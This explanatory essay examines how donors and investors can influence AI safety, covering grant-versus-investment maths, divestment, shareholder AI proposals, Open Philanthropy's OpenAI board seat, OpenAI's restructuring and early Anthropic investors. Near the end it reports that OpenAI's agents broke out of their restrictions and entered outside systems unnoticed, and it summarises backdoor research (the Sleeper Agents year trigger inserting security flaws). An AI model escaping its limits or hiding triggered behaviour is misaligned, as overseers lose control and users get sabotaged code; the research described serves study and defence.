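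It is harder to see what an investor adds if they expect a full market return, because ordinary investors should want the same deal. Brest and Born think such an investor can still make a difference where ordinary investors overlook a company, perhaps because it is too small to justify the research or because they wrongly assume that a socially useful business can't make money. A grantmaker that has funded interpretability research for years might recognise a good start-up that a general technology fund would reject. But venture capitalists often claim to see what others miss, and Brest and colleagues are sceptical of such claims.

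They also point out that a fund promising both profit and social benefit can measure only the profit well, so it tends to sacrifice the benefit when the two conflict. Their example is a $2 billion fund that the private equity firm TPG launched with the singer Bono. The fund had its own measures of social value, but its managers' pay depended only on financial results.

Audrey Choi, replying to Brest and Born in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, thought many investors would do better to ask how to bring about change as widely and quickly as possible. She may be right about a bank trying to change a whole market, but that question doesn't help a donor with $1 million choose between shares and a grant.

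### A test for comparing an investment with a grant

Suppose the donor puts the $1 million into a safety start-up. Let *a* be the fraction of the money that pays for activity that would not otherwise have happened, and *L* the fraction that such investments lose on average. The investment produces *a* × $1 million of extra activity and costs the donor *L* × $1 million, so

extra activity per dollar lost = a / L

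A grant is never repaid, so its *L* is 1. If all of it is additional, its *a* is also 1, and each dollar lost buys one dollar of activity.

Now suppose the investment loses 30% on average. For example, out of ten investments of $1 million, seven might fail completely and the other three return $7 million in total. If 30% of the money is additional, each dollar lost buys 0.3 / 0.3 = $1 of extra activity, the same as the grant. If 60% is additional, each dollar lost buys $2. An investment can therefore compete with a grant even when most of the money would have come from someone else.

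The comparison assumes that a dollar spent by the company does as much good as a dollar spent by the charity. If only half of the company's extra work serves the mission, the result halves. The comparison also assumes that no other funder would have covered any of the grant. If another funder would have covered a third of it, the investment only has to beat 67 cents per dollar granted. Finally, it assumes that the money returned by the investment goes to good causes again.

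Most of the advantage can disappear over time, because the money could have grown elsewhere. Suppose the investment returns 70 cents on the dollar after seven years, while an ordinary portfolio would have grown to $1.50. The donor then loses 80 cents out of a possible $1.50, so the true *L* is 0.53. Each dollar lost buys 56 cents of extra activity if *a* is 0.3, and $1.13 if it is 0.6.

The formula is also easy to misuse when *L* is close to zero, because the result becomes enormous. Other investors would usually have taken a deal with no expected loss, so *a* is probably close to zero as well. Donors should estimate *a* first, by asking whether the company could have filled the round without them, and if so, how much later and on what terms. In a round with more offers than it needs, *a* might be 0.02. With a 30% loss, each dollar lost would then buy about 7 cents of extra work.

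We have so far treated extra activity as good, but at a frontier AI company it includes building more capable models sooner, which a donor may not want to fund at all.

### Refusing to hold shares

An investor who dislikes what a company does can sell its shares or never buy them. Economists call this *exit*. The alternative is *voice*, which means voting or arguing as an owner. Since a sale passes the shares to somebody else, exit puts financial pressure on a company only by raising its cost of capital, the return it has to offer to attract investors.

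Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate how large that effect is. When ethical investors sell the shares of "dirty" companies, other investors have to hold more of them than they otherwise would, and they want a lower price in return. How much lower depends on three numbers:

- the share of all stock market wealth that belongs to ethical investors
- the share of companies that they avoid
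- how closely the returns of dirty and clean companies move together.

The result depends mostly on the third number. If the two groups of shares rise and fall together, an investor who swaps clean shares for dirty ones takes on hardly any extra risk, so a tiny discount is enough to persuade them. In the United States, ethical investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies, and the two groups of shares move very closely together. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 of a percentage point). A company that raises $1 billion would pay about $44,000 more a year. Ethical investors would have to own more than 80% of the market for the effect to matter.

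The estimate depends heavily on how one counts ethical investors, but even a high count leaves the effect too small to change what companies invest in. Using the industry trade group's much higher count raises the effect to 8 basis points, according to an interview in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*. That would be $800,000 a year on the same $1 billion. Berk and van Binsbergen also found that when companies joined or left a leading index of socially responsible US shares, there was little effect on their share prices.

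Some evidence points the other way. Advisor Perspectives (2022) describes a 2019 study in which companies with worse environmental and social scores had higher expected returns, by 13 basis points a month for each standard deviation in score, or more than 1.5 percentage points a year. If ethical investors caused that whole gap, exit would be powerful. But investors may want a higher return from such companies because lawsuits and new regulations are more likely to hit them. A similar dispute arose over tobacco and other "sin" stocks, which seemed to earn unusually high returns until a later study accounted for other known influences on share prices.

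A better reply to Berk and van Binsbergen is that their model describes large portfolios of listed shares. A young company may have only two or three interested investors, and if one refuses, the company may have to accept a much lower price or close. Refusing to fund a careless start-up could therefore matter, particularly if the investor is well known and others follow its lead. Frontier AI companies, however, raise money from so many investors that a charity's refusal would leave more shares for the others.

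Exit can also work through publicity. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, who mainly argue for voice, concede that a divestment campaign makes news every time a famous person or institution joins it, while a shareholder vote makes news twice at most. They also suggest that workers who refuse to join a company may hurt it more than customers who refuse to buy, because highly qualified people are harder to replace. This seems relevant to AI companies, which pay some researchers millions of dollars a year.

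### Voting and arguing as an owner

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compare the two strategies in a simple model. A company can spend *d* on precautions that would save other people from harm worth *h*. Precautions are worthwhile for society if *h* is larger than *d*. Each shareholder gives some weight *w* to the welfare of others, where 0 means complete selfishness and 1 means caring about a stranger's dollar as much as one's own. Someone who owns a fraction *s* of the company votes for the precautions if

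w × (h − d) > s × d

Suppose the precautions cost $100 million and prevent $300 million of harm. If the company took them, a shareholder with a millionth of the company would lose $100, and society would gain a net $200 million. That shareholder votes yes as long as *w* is above 0.0000005. So if most shareholders care about other people even slightly, the company takes the precautions.

Exit requires much more of investors than voice does. Someone who sells gives up a good investment, while selfish investors buy the shares and undo most of the effect. With the same numbers, nobody in the model divests unless at least some investors have a *w* of 0.25 or more. Exit can also do harm by pushing companies to take precautions that cost more than they are worth. It works better than voice only when most shareholders are entirely selfish, because they would vote against any precautions.

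The model assumes a binding vote on a clear question, with costs and benefits that everyone knows. Most American shareholder proposals are only requests, and nobody knows the value of *h* for a frontier AI model. Managers know more about the risks than shareholders do and may not want to disclose them. Broccardo and colleagues also note that funds vote most people's shares for them, and that the law may require those funds to consider only their clients' financial interests.

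The best-known evidence on voice comes from private discussions with companies, not votes. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) summarises a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li. It covers one large investment manager that pressed 613 listed US companies for changes between 1999 and 2009. Of the manager's 2,152 attempts, 18% succeeded. The rate was 24% for requests about how the company was run and 13% for environmental and social ones. Success took almost a year and a half on average. It was more likely when the company cared about its reputation and when other investors joined in.

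Shares in companies that agreed to a request rose by 7.1% more than comparable shares over the following year, while shares in companies that refused showed no significant difference. This is encouraging for ordinary investors but a reason for caution in AI safety, because it suggests that companies mostly agreed to changes that were also good for business. A request to delay a profitable model would conflict with the company's business interests, and a frontier company may release several models in a year and a half.

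Engine No. 1, a small investment fund, achieved the most famous recent success. In 2021 it owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil and persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the company's twelve-member board. It won over the largest fund managers by arguing that Exxon's neglect of the shift away from fossil fuels was bad for long-term profits.

The victory changed Exxon less than many supporters had hoped. In 2022 the company set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but the goal excluded emissions from the fuel it sells. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion. In 2024 it sued two investor groups to keep their climate proposal off the ballot, and they withdrew it. An analyst quoted in Grogan-Fenn's *Shareholder Setback* (2025) cited that lawsuit as part of a broader pushback against shareholder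 proposals. The large fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have also pulled back amid a political backlash against this kind of investing, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026).

### How shareholders have voted on AI

Arjuna Capital, one of the groups that Exxon sued, also led the first wave of shareholder proposals on generative AI. The proposals asked companies to report on the risk that their AI tools would spread misinformation. The one at Microsoft won 21% of the vote in December 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

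Support has since fallen while the number of proposals has grown. Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4% of the vote in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

These averages understate outside investors' support for shareholder proposals, because the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with ten votes each. They control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, although they own less than 20% of either company's value. Two analyses estimate how the other shareholders voted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) removes all ten-vote shares, and *Meta AGM Results*, from a newsletter on corporate governance, removes Mark Zuckerberg's votes. Both assume the votes they remove went against every shareholder proposal. For Microsoft,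 the latest figure comes from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour | Estimate without the founders' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
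| Meta, 2026 | Report on the data used to train AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on how AI data centres affect climate goals | 18.4% | No ten-vote shares |
| Amazon, 2026 | Set up an AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% | No ten-vote shares |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights | Over 26% | No ten-vote shares |

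Founder control makes it almost impossible for shareholder proposals to pass at Alphabet and Meta, but on these estimates every AI proposal would have failed even without it. Outside shareholders will defy the founders on other subjects. An estimated 96% of them at Alphabet and 85% at Meta voted to give every share one vote, though both proposals lost. Anthropic's voting structure also leaves its public shareholders with very little control.

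None of the proposals in the table asks a company to test for catastrophic risks or to delay a dangerous model. The closest was probably the one to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI, which received little support. Glass Lewis attributes this to investors' reluctance to overrule a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. An AI safety proposal would have to meet that standard for a harm that has not yet occurred.

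A proposal can influence a company without passing. Alphabet set up a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and later cited it as a reason to vote against the audit committee proposal. Alphabet may have created the committee to head off such demands, or for other reasons. At Microsoft, 56 shareholders with more than $300 million of stock have resubmitted the human rights proposal for the meeting on 8 December 2026, compared with 60 filers holding $80 million last year.

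Shareholders may be losing the ability to bring proposals to a vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, used to say in advance whether it agreed that a company could leave a proposal off the ballot. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The SEC agreed in only five cases, and four of the other proposals went to a vote. The SEC then stopped reviewing most such requests. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals, and none went to a vote.

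In September 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, proposed to end the agency's oversight of shareholder proposals and leave it to the states. CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reports that Microsoft has agreed with the National Legal and Policy Center to keep its current rules for a year. The center is a conservative group that also filed the proposals on training data at Alphabet and Meta. A charity that planned to buy a few shares and file proposals every year could not rely on that option lasting long.

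### Would 1% of all managed money be enough?

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that market incentives could bring in funding for safety research. One version of this argument is that redirecting 1% of the assets that investment managers control would provide far more money than philanthropists give to AI safety.

The arithmetic is right. Brest and colleagues cite a trade group's figure of $8.72 trillion for socially responsible investment in the United States in 2016, about 20% of all managed money. The total was therefore around $44 trillion, and redirecting 1% of it would move $440 billion. The funders on Manifund's list expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, so the redirected money would match their giving if about 0.4% of it became extra safety work.

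But it matters where the money goes. If managers sold shares in careless AI companies and bought shares in careful ones, $440 billion of stock would change owners, but safety researchers might receive none of the money. If managers tried to put it all into new safety companies, they would find far too few to use it, since $440 billion is more than twice the $190 billion of venture capital that went to the whole AI industry in 2025. Pension managers also have a duty to seek a proper return, so they could not treat most of the money as a gift. Finally, the $440 billion is a stock of wealth that managers could move once, so it is not directly comparable to the $1.85 billion that donors expect to give in a single year.

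Moreira Tomei and colleagues have a more plausible case when they explain how markets could make carelessness expensive. They discuss insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' checks on companies before they invest. Their formula for what an AI project is worth to a cautious investor is

risk-adjusted value = E − λσ

where *E* is the expected profit, *σ* is how widely the profit might vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Take a project with an expected profit of $100 million, a *σ* of $60 million and an investor whose *λ* is 0.5. It is worth $70 million. If a good safety audit cut *σ* to $40 million, the value would rise to $80 million, and the company could pay up to $10 million for the audit and still come out ahead.

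For now, few investors seem to ask for such audits. Adekoya (2025) reviewed four leading American venture capital firms and found that few venture investors have a public policy on AI safety. A donor could pay for common disclosure standards, so that investors would at least know what to ask.

Even with better information, an investor's calculation would leave out much of the danger. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that *E* is the investor's own expected return, which does not normally include harm to other people. A catastrophe that mostly hurts outsiders would affect *E* only to the extent that courts or regulators would make the company pay for it.

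## What did donors gain by backing OpenAI?

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) got its executive director onto OpenAI's board through a grant in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to sell. A board seat gives more power than shareholder votes, which have had little effect on frontier AI companies. Directors see confidential plans, question managers and decide who runs the company. OpenAI has since become one of the world's most valuable companies, and the original nonprofit holds a stake worth more than $100 billion, but the donors who paid for the early work have no control over that stake.

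### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI, paid over three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal.

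The funder expected to gain more from its partnership with OpenAI than from the work its money would pay for. It wanted to be close to one of the few industry groups trying to build transformative AI, and thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. That forecast has held up well, but OpenAI's importance did not guarantee the funder much influence over the company.

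The $30 million grant to OpenAI was very large for the field. In 2016, the funder had given $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit. By one critic's count, the OpenAI grant exceeded all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined.

The grant was small compared with the $1 billion that OpenAI's founding supporters had pledged, but most of that money never came. OpenAI later put its total donations at about $130 million, which would make the grant more than a fifth of them. The nonprofit spent $51 million in 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), so the grant's $10 million a year covered about a fifth of that year's expenses.

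Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising groups. The disclosure let readers take these ties into account, but the funder had still chosen OpenAI partly on the advice of a group that included two OpenAI employees.

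### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than it could expect from donors. It created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, with the nonprofit's board in control. Karnofsky was on the board at the time, but how he argued or voted is not public.

Investors and employees could earn money only up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Microsoft soon became the main investor and had committed more than $13 billion by 2024.

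In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss doubts that such caps make investors more careful. A large technology company may invest mainly to get early access to the technology or to sell computing power, and the cap limits neither benefit. A cap can even make investors less patient. An investor whose stake is already close to its limit gains almost nothing from a costly precaution that would make the company more valuable in ten years.

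The charity shrank after the change. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and it gave away $7.6 million in 2024, WTOP News reports. For several years its main function was to hold legal control of the company.

### How the seat passed on, and how it was lost

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was starting Anthropic, a direct competitor, with her brother and other former OpenAI staff. The funder lost its board seat because of the same ties that had brought it close to OpenAI.

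Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who had previously worked for Open Philanthropy, became a director that year. The published terms of the grant did not give the funder the right to choose a successor. According to Weiss, OpenAI's 2016 bylaws gave the directors the exclusive right to appoint and remove one another. The funder had also already made the last of its three yearly payments, so it had no money left to withhold.

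In 2023 three other directors left, and by November the board had six members. On 17 November four of them, including Toner, removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Four was the smallest possible majority, so the removal, which was the most consequential known use of the seat, required Toner's vote.

The decision to remove Altman lasted five days. Microsoft said it would hire him to lead a new AI team, and almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Many had a financial reason, since they were about to get the chance to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board, including Toner.

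Whether the board removed Altman over safety is still disputed. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down, that concerns about product safety had not caused the removal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. Altman then rejoined the board.

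### Was the grant a mistake?

Many critics think the grant helped to speed up AI. OpenAI's research was uncertain, so a little more money meant a few more attempts at a breakthrough. One critic compared this to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with a 1% chance that any ball wins. The chance of at least one win in *n* draws is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With $100 million, OpenAI would have a 63% chance of winning, and a $30 million grant would raise that to 73%. If OpenAI could have raised $300 million anyway, the grant would add only about one percentage point, from 95% to 96%. So the grant's effect on the pace of AI depends mostly on how easily OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere.

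A defender of the grant, who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would almost certainly have gone ahead without it. In that case, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier and set up its for-profit company sooner. Other founding donors might also have given more.

This is a good reply to the complaint about speed, but it weakens the case that the grant bought influence. If OpenAI hardly needed the money, it had little reason to do what the funder wanted. The same defender recalled that Altman had offered the seat as a friendly invitation and wouldn't have minded a refusal. Karnofsky might therefore have got the seat for a much smaller grant, or for nothing.

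Other critics argue that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement. A grant from the leading AI safety funder signaled to researchers who worried about AI that OpenAI was a respectable place to work. That endorsement would have been valuable even if the money wasn't, and the funder could not take it back when OpenAI changed its legal form two years later.

Another complaint is that nobody defended the board seat. A written right to name a successor would have helped when Karnofsky left, and yearly payments conditional on keeping a director would have given the funder some leverage for longer. It is less clear that either would have mattered in November 2023, when Toner still had the seat and the staff were ready to leave.

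Little is known about what Karnofsky achieved in his four years on the board. The defender says he made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Directors work in private, and it is hard to show that a company would have behaved differently without one of them. But Open Philanthropy had planned to judge the partnership partly by whether it made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. If a donor cannot measure that difference, it has no good way to decide whether to pay for another board seat.

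### The 2025 restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's control. Investors reportedly made a $6.6 billion funding round conditional on OpenAI restructuring and lifting a profit cap within two years. Researchers, law professors and former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

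The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The other owners got ordinary shares in place of their capped stakes.

Whether this was a good exchange for the charity depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose that the owners of capped stakes could together have received at most *C* before the nonprofit got anything, and that OpenAI is eventually worth *V*. Leaving aside the warrant and any new shares, the old terms were better for the nonprofit if

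V − C > 0.26V, or V > 1.35C

OpenAI never published *C*. If *C* was $1 trillion, the old claim would have paid nothing at the 2025 valuation of $500 billion, while the new stake was worth $130 billion. At a valuation of $4 trillion, the old claim would have paid $3 trillion and the new stake about $1 trillion. The charity gained in ordinary cases but gave up most of its claim in the extreme ones that the caps were meant for, although the warrant restores part of that claim.

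The attorneys general supervise charities, so they could have gone to court to block the deal. They agreed not to object on terms that included the following:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can order precautions, up to stopping a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
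- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

OpenAI also promised California that it would stay in the state.

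These terms are stronger than anything a shareholder proposal has won from a frontier company, but they are narrower than the old arrangement, which legally required the for-profit arm to pursue the nonprofit's mission in everything it did. Outside safety and security, the company's directors now have only the usual duties of directors of a public benefit corporation. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board, so in most disputes the Foundation's directors would have to overrule decisions they had made as company directors.

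### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI roughly $38 million, sued in 2024, by which time he also owned a competitor, xAI. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity's mission. He wanted Altman removed, the restructuring undone and up to $150 billion in damages, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

Musk lost his case against OpenAI in May 2026. A nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said that he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. According to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), OpenAI showed evidence that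 he had agreed in 2018 that it would probably need a for-profit arm to attract large investors. An antitrust claim about OpenAI's and Microsoft's fundraising remained open after the verdict, and Musk announced an appeal.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its commitments to its donors. But the verdict shows that a donor who objects to a charity's change of direction has to act quickly, even before the consequences are clear. The attorneys general, who did not have to prove they had donated, got enforceable terms without a trial.

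### The Foundation's money and powers in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. Those holdings are more than a thousand times what OpenAI's early donors gave in total. This may be an unmatched return on charitable money, but the Foundation's own board decides how to spend it.

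The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent very little of its wealth. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion, with no deadline, for health and "AI resilience" (preparing society for AI's risks). In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within the year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to fulfill the $25 billion pledge.

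The Foundation files as a public charity, so the 5% payout rule, which would require it to distribute roughly $8 billion a year, doesn't apply. It would struggle to pay that much in cash because nearly all its wealth is in one unlisted company.

Only part of the money, the $250 million on Manifund's list, goes to the risks that OpenAI's early safety-minded donors had in mind. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the resilience programme covers model safety, young people's use of AI and biological threats, and that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads it. The Foundation has also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to run its work on diseases. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes another $50 million that went to 163 community nonprofits, many of them outside AI.

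The Foundation's power over releases may matter more than its grants. Its safety committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, including the recent Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). In 2026 OpenAI's agents repeatedly broke out of their restrictions and got into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. Kolter had not commented publicly on these incidents by September. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how the committee weighs risks or what would make it stop a release.

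That month Paul Christiano, one of the two OpenAI researchers who had advised Open Philanthropy in 2017, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He hoped to help with oversight and asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

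Christiano was appointed seven weeks before the deadline for the Foundation to have a second director who is not on the company's board, a condition he will meet if he stays off that board. No donor had to pay $30 million for his appointment. He helped invent a standard method of training language models and later founded a nonprofit that studies whether models are dangerous. AI safety donors may gain more influence over boards by funding the careers of people like him than by paying companies for seats.

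### What is legal control worth?

Weiss argues that formal power over a company gives less control than it seems to, because the company also depends on people who can leave. Investors can refuse the next round of funding, a supplier of computing power can favour another company, and a famous chief executive can quit and take the staff. Any of them can put pressure on directors who have no financial interest in the company and care only about the public good.

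Weiss shows this with an example. A company run by such directors has a product whose value to society is *V*. A safety feature would raise that value by 10 but reduce profits. Unless the company releases the product immediately, its only investor will withdraw and the company will close. Closing has a value of 0.

| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | What the directors do without pressure | What they do under pressure | Loss to society |
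|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Let the company close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the directors give in even though they are honest and have full legal control, because a less safe product that does some good is better than none. Only directors who put safety above every other benefit would refuse, and Weiss thinks such directors would make other decisions badly.

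The threat is stronger if a competitor would take the company's place. If closing would let a rival release a product worth −8, the directors would release their own product at −5, although in Weiss's example they would have let the company close. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argue more generally in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that one careful laboratory achieves little if its competitors hurry ahead. Toner reportedly told OpenAI executives in November 2023 that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But Microsoft was offering to hire the staff, so destroying OpenAI would probably have moved the work to a company that no charity controlled.

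Well-intentioned directors can also be incompetent. Weiss distinguishes between harm that managers cause because their interests differ from society's and harm they cause by misjudging a technology. Independent directors reduce the first kind but may increase the second, because they know less about the product than the people who built it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they had not prepared investors or employees for the decision and never gave the public a detailed reason for it.

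Legal control still has some value. Without it, OpenAI could have restructured in 2025 like an ordinary company, and the attorneys general would have had much less to bargain over. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that foundations have long owned businesses in Denmark and elsewhere with fairly good results, although few of those businesses have needed nearly as much outside money as OpenAI. They suggest that regulators could favour companies with stronger governance, or that governments or AI safety organisations could have the right to appoint a few directors. Open Philanthropy had no such right when Karnofsky left the board.

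OpenAI's need for outside money has grown since the restructuring. It is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted in its latest round, and it plans to sell shares to the public next year. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December that most projects should aim for results within about six months.

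If the safety committee stopped a major release for half a year, OpenAI would have to persuade investors to keep funding it. At the current rate, it would burn more than $20 billion in that time, before counting lost sales. The Foundation could not cover that sum because its $167 billion is almost entirely OpenAI stock, which would lose value just when investors were leaving.

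## What did safety-minded investors gain by backing Anthropic?

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It was a company from the start, so people worried about AI could buy shares in it, which nobody could do at OpenAI in 2017. Investors from the first round who kept their shares have made hundreds of times their money. They also had some formal power over the company at first but have lost nearly all of it.

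### The first two rounds

Jaan Tallinn led the first round, which raised $124 million and valued Anthropic at $461 million, according to Singh in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Together, the first-round investors bought roughly a quarter of the company and gained the right to elect one director. Vox reported in 2023 that this director was Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking.

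Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and donated to AI safety, led Anthropic's second funding round in 2022. It raised $580 million at a valuation of $3 billion. FTX invested $500 million for about a sixth of the company, but its shares had no voting rights.

The three stakes ended up in very different places:

- Tallinn was still an investor when Anthropic went public in November 2026. The size of his stake is not public, because the company generally did not name investors with less than 5%, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explains.
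- Moskovitz moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle.
- FTX collapsed in late 2022, and its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. At the price of the November share sale they would have been worth roughly $37 billion, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*.

An investor who held on to second-round shares would therefore have made about 74 times their money (37 ÷ 0.5), while the FTX estate made 2.6 times. Judging by the two valuations, first-round shares cost at most a quarter as much, so an investor who put $10 million into that round and never sold would have about $3 billion or more. Few ways of raising money for charity bring returns this high, but Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments were also supposed to help a careful company enter a dangerous industry.

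### The case for a safety-focused developer

Anthropic's founders believed that people who want AI to be safe should build some of the most capable models themselves. They could then run experiments that outsiders cannot, set an example for rivals and speak to governments with the authority of a leading developer.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by access to frontier models. A Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, plan one experiment that needed such access. Hubinger wanted to give a version of Claude a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, then see whether ordinary training would remove the deception.

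In related work, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models tested. A university with only small models could have missed that. But Delaney and colleagues found that company researchers published little work of this kind in the early years. Outsiders can now run many such experiments on models that anyone can download.

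There is better evidence that rivals followed Anthropic's example. In September 2023 Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which tied the safeguards a model would need to the results of tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar *Preparedness Framework* three months later, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Both companies may also have been responding to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was promoting the same idea, and to governments, which were asking companies for such policies.

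California made part of the practice compulsory in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Support from a company that will have to obey a law, which no charity could have given, makes it harder for other companies to argue that the law is unworkable.

### Did the early money speed up the race?

Critics reply that Anthropic gave OpenAI and Google another strong competitor and so another reason to hurry. Anthropic once seemed to share this worry. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it to the public. But in 2023 Anthropic also told investors that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

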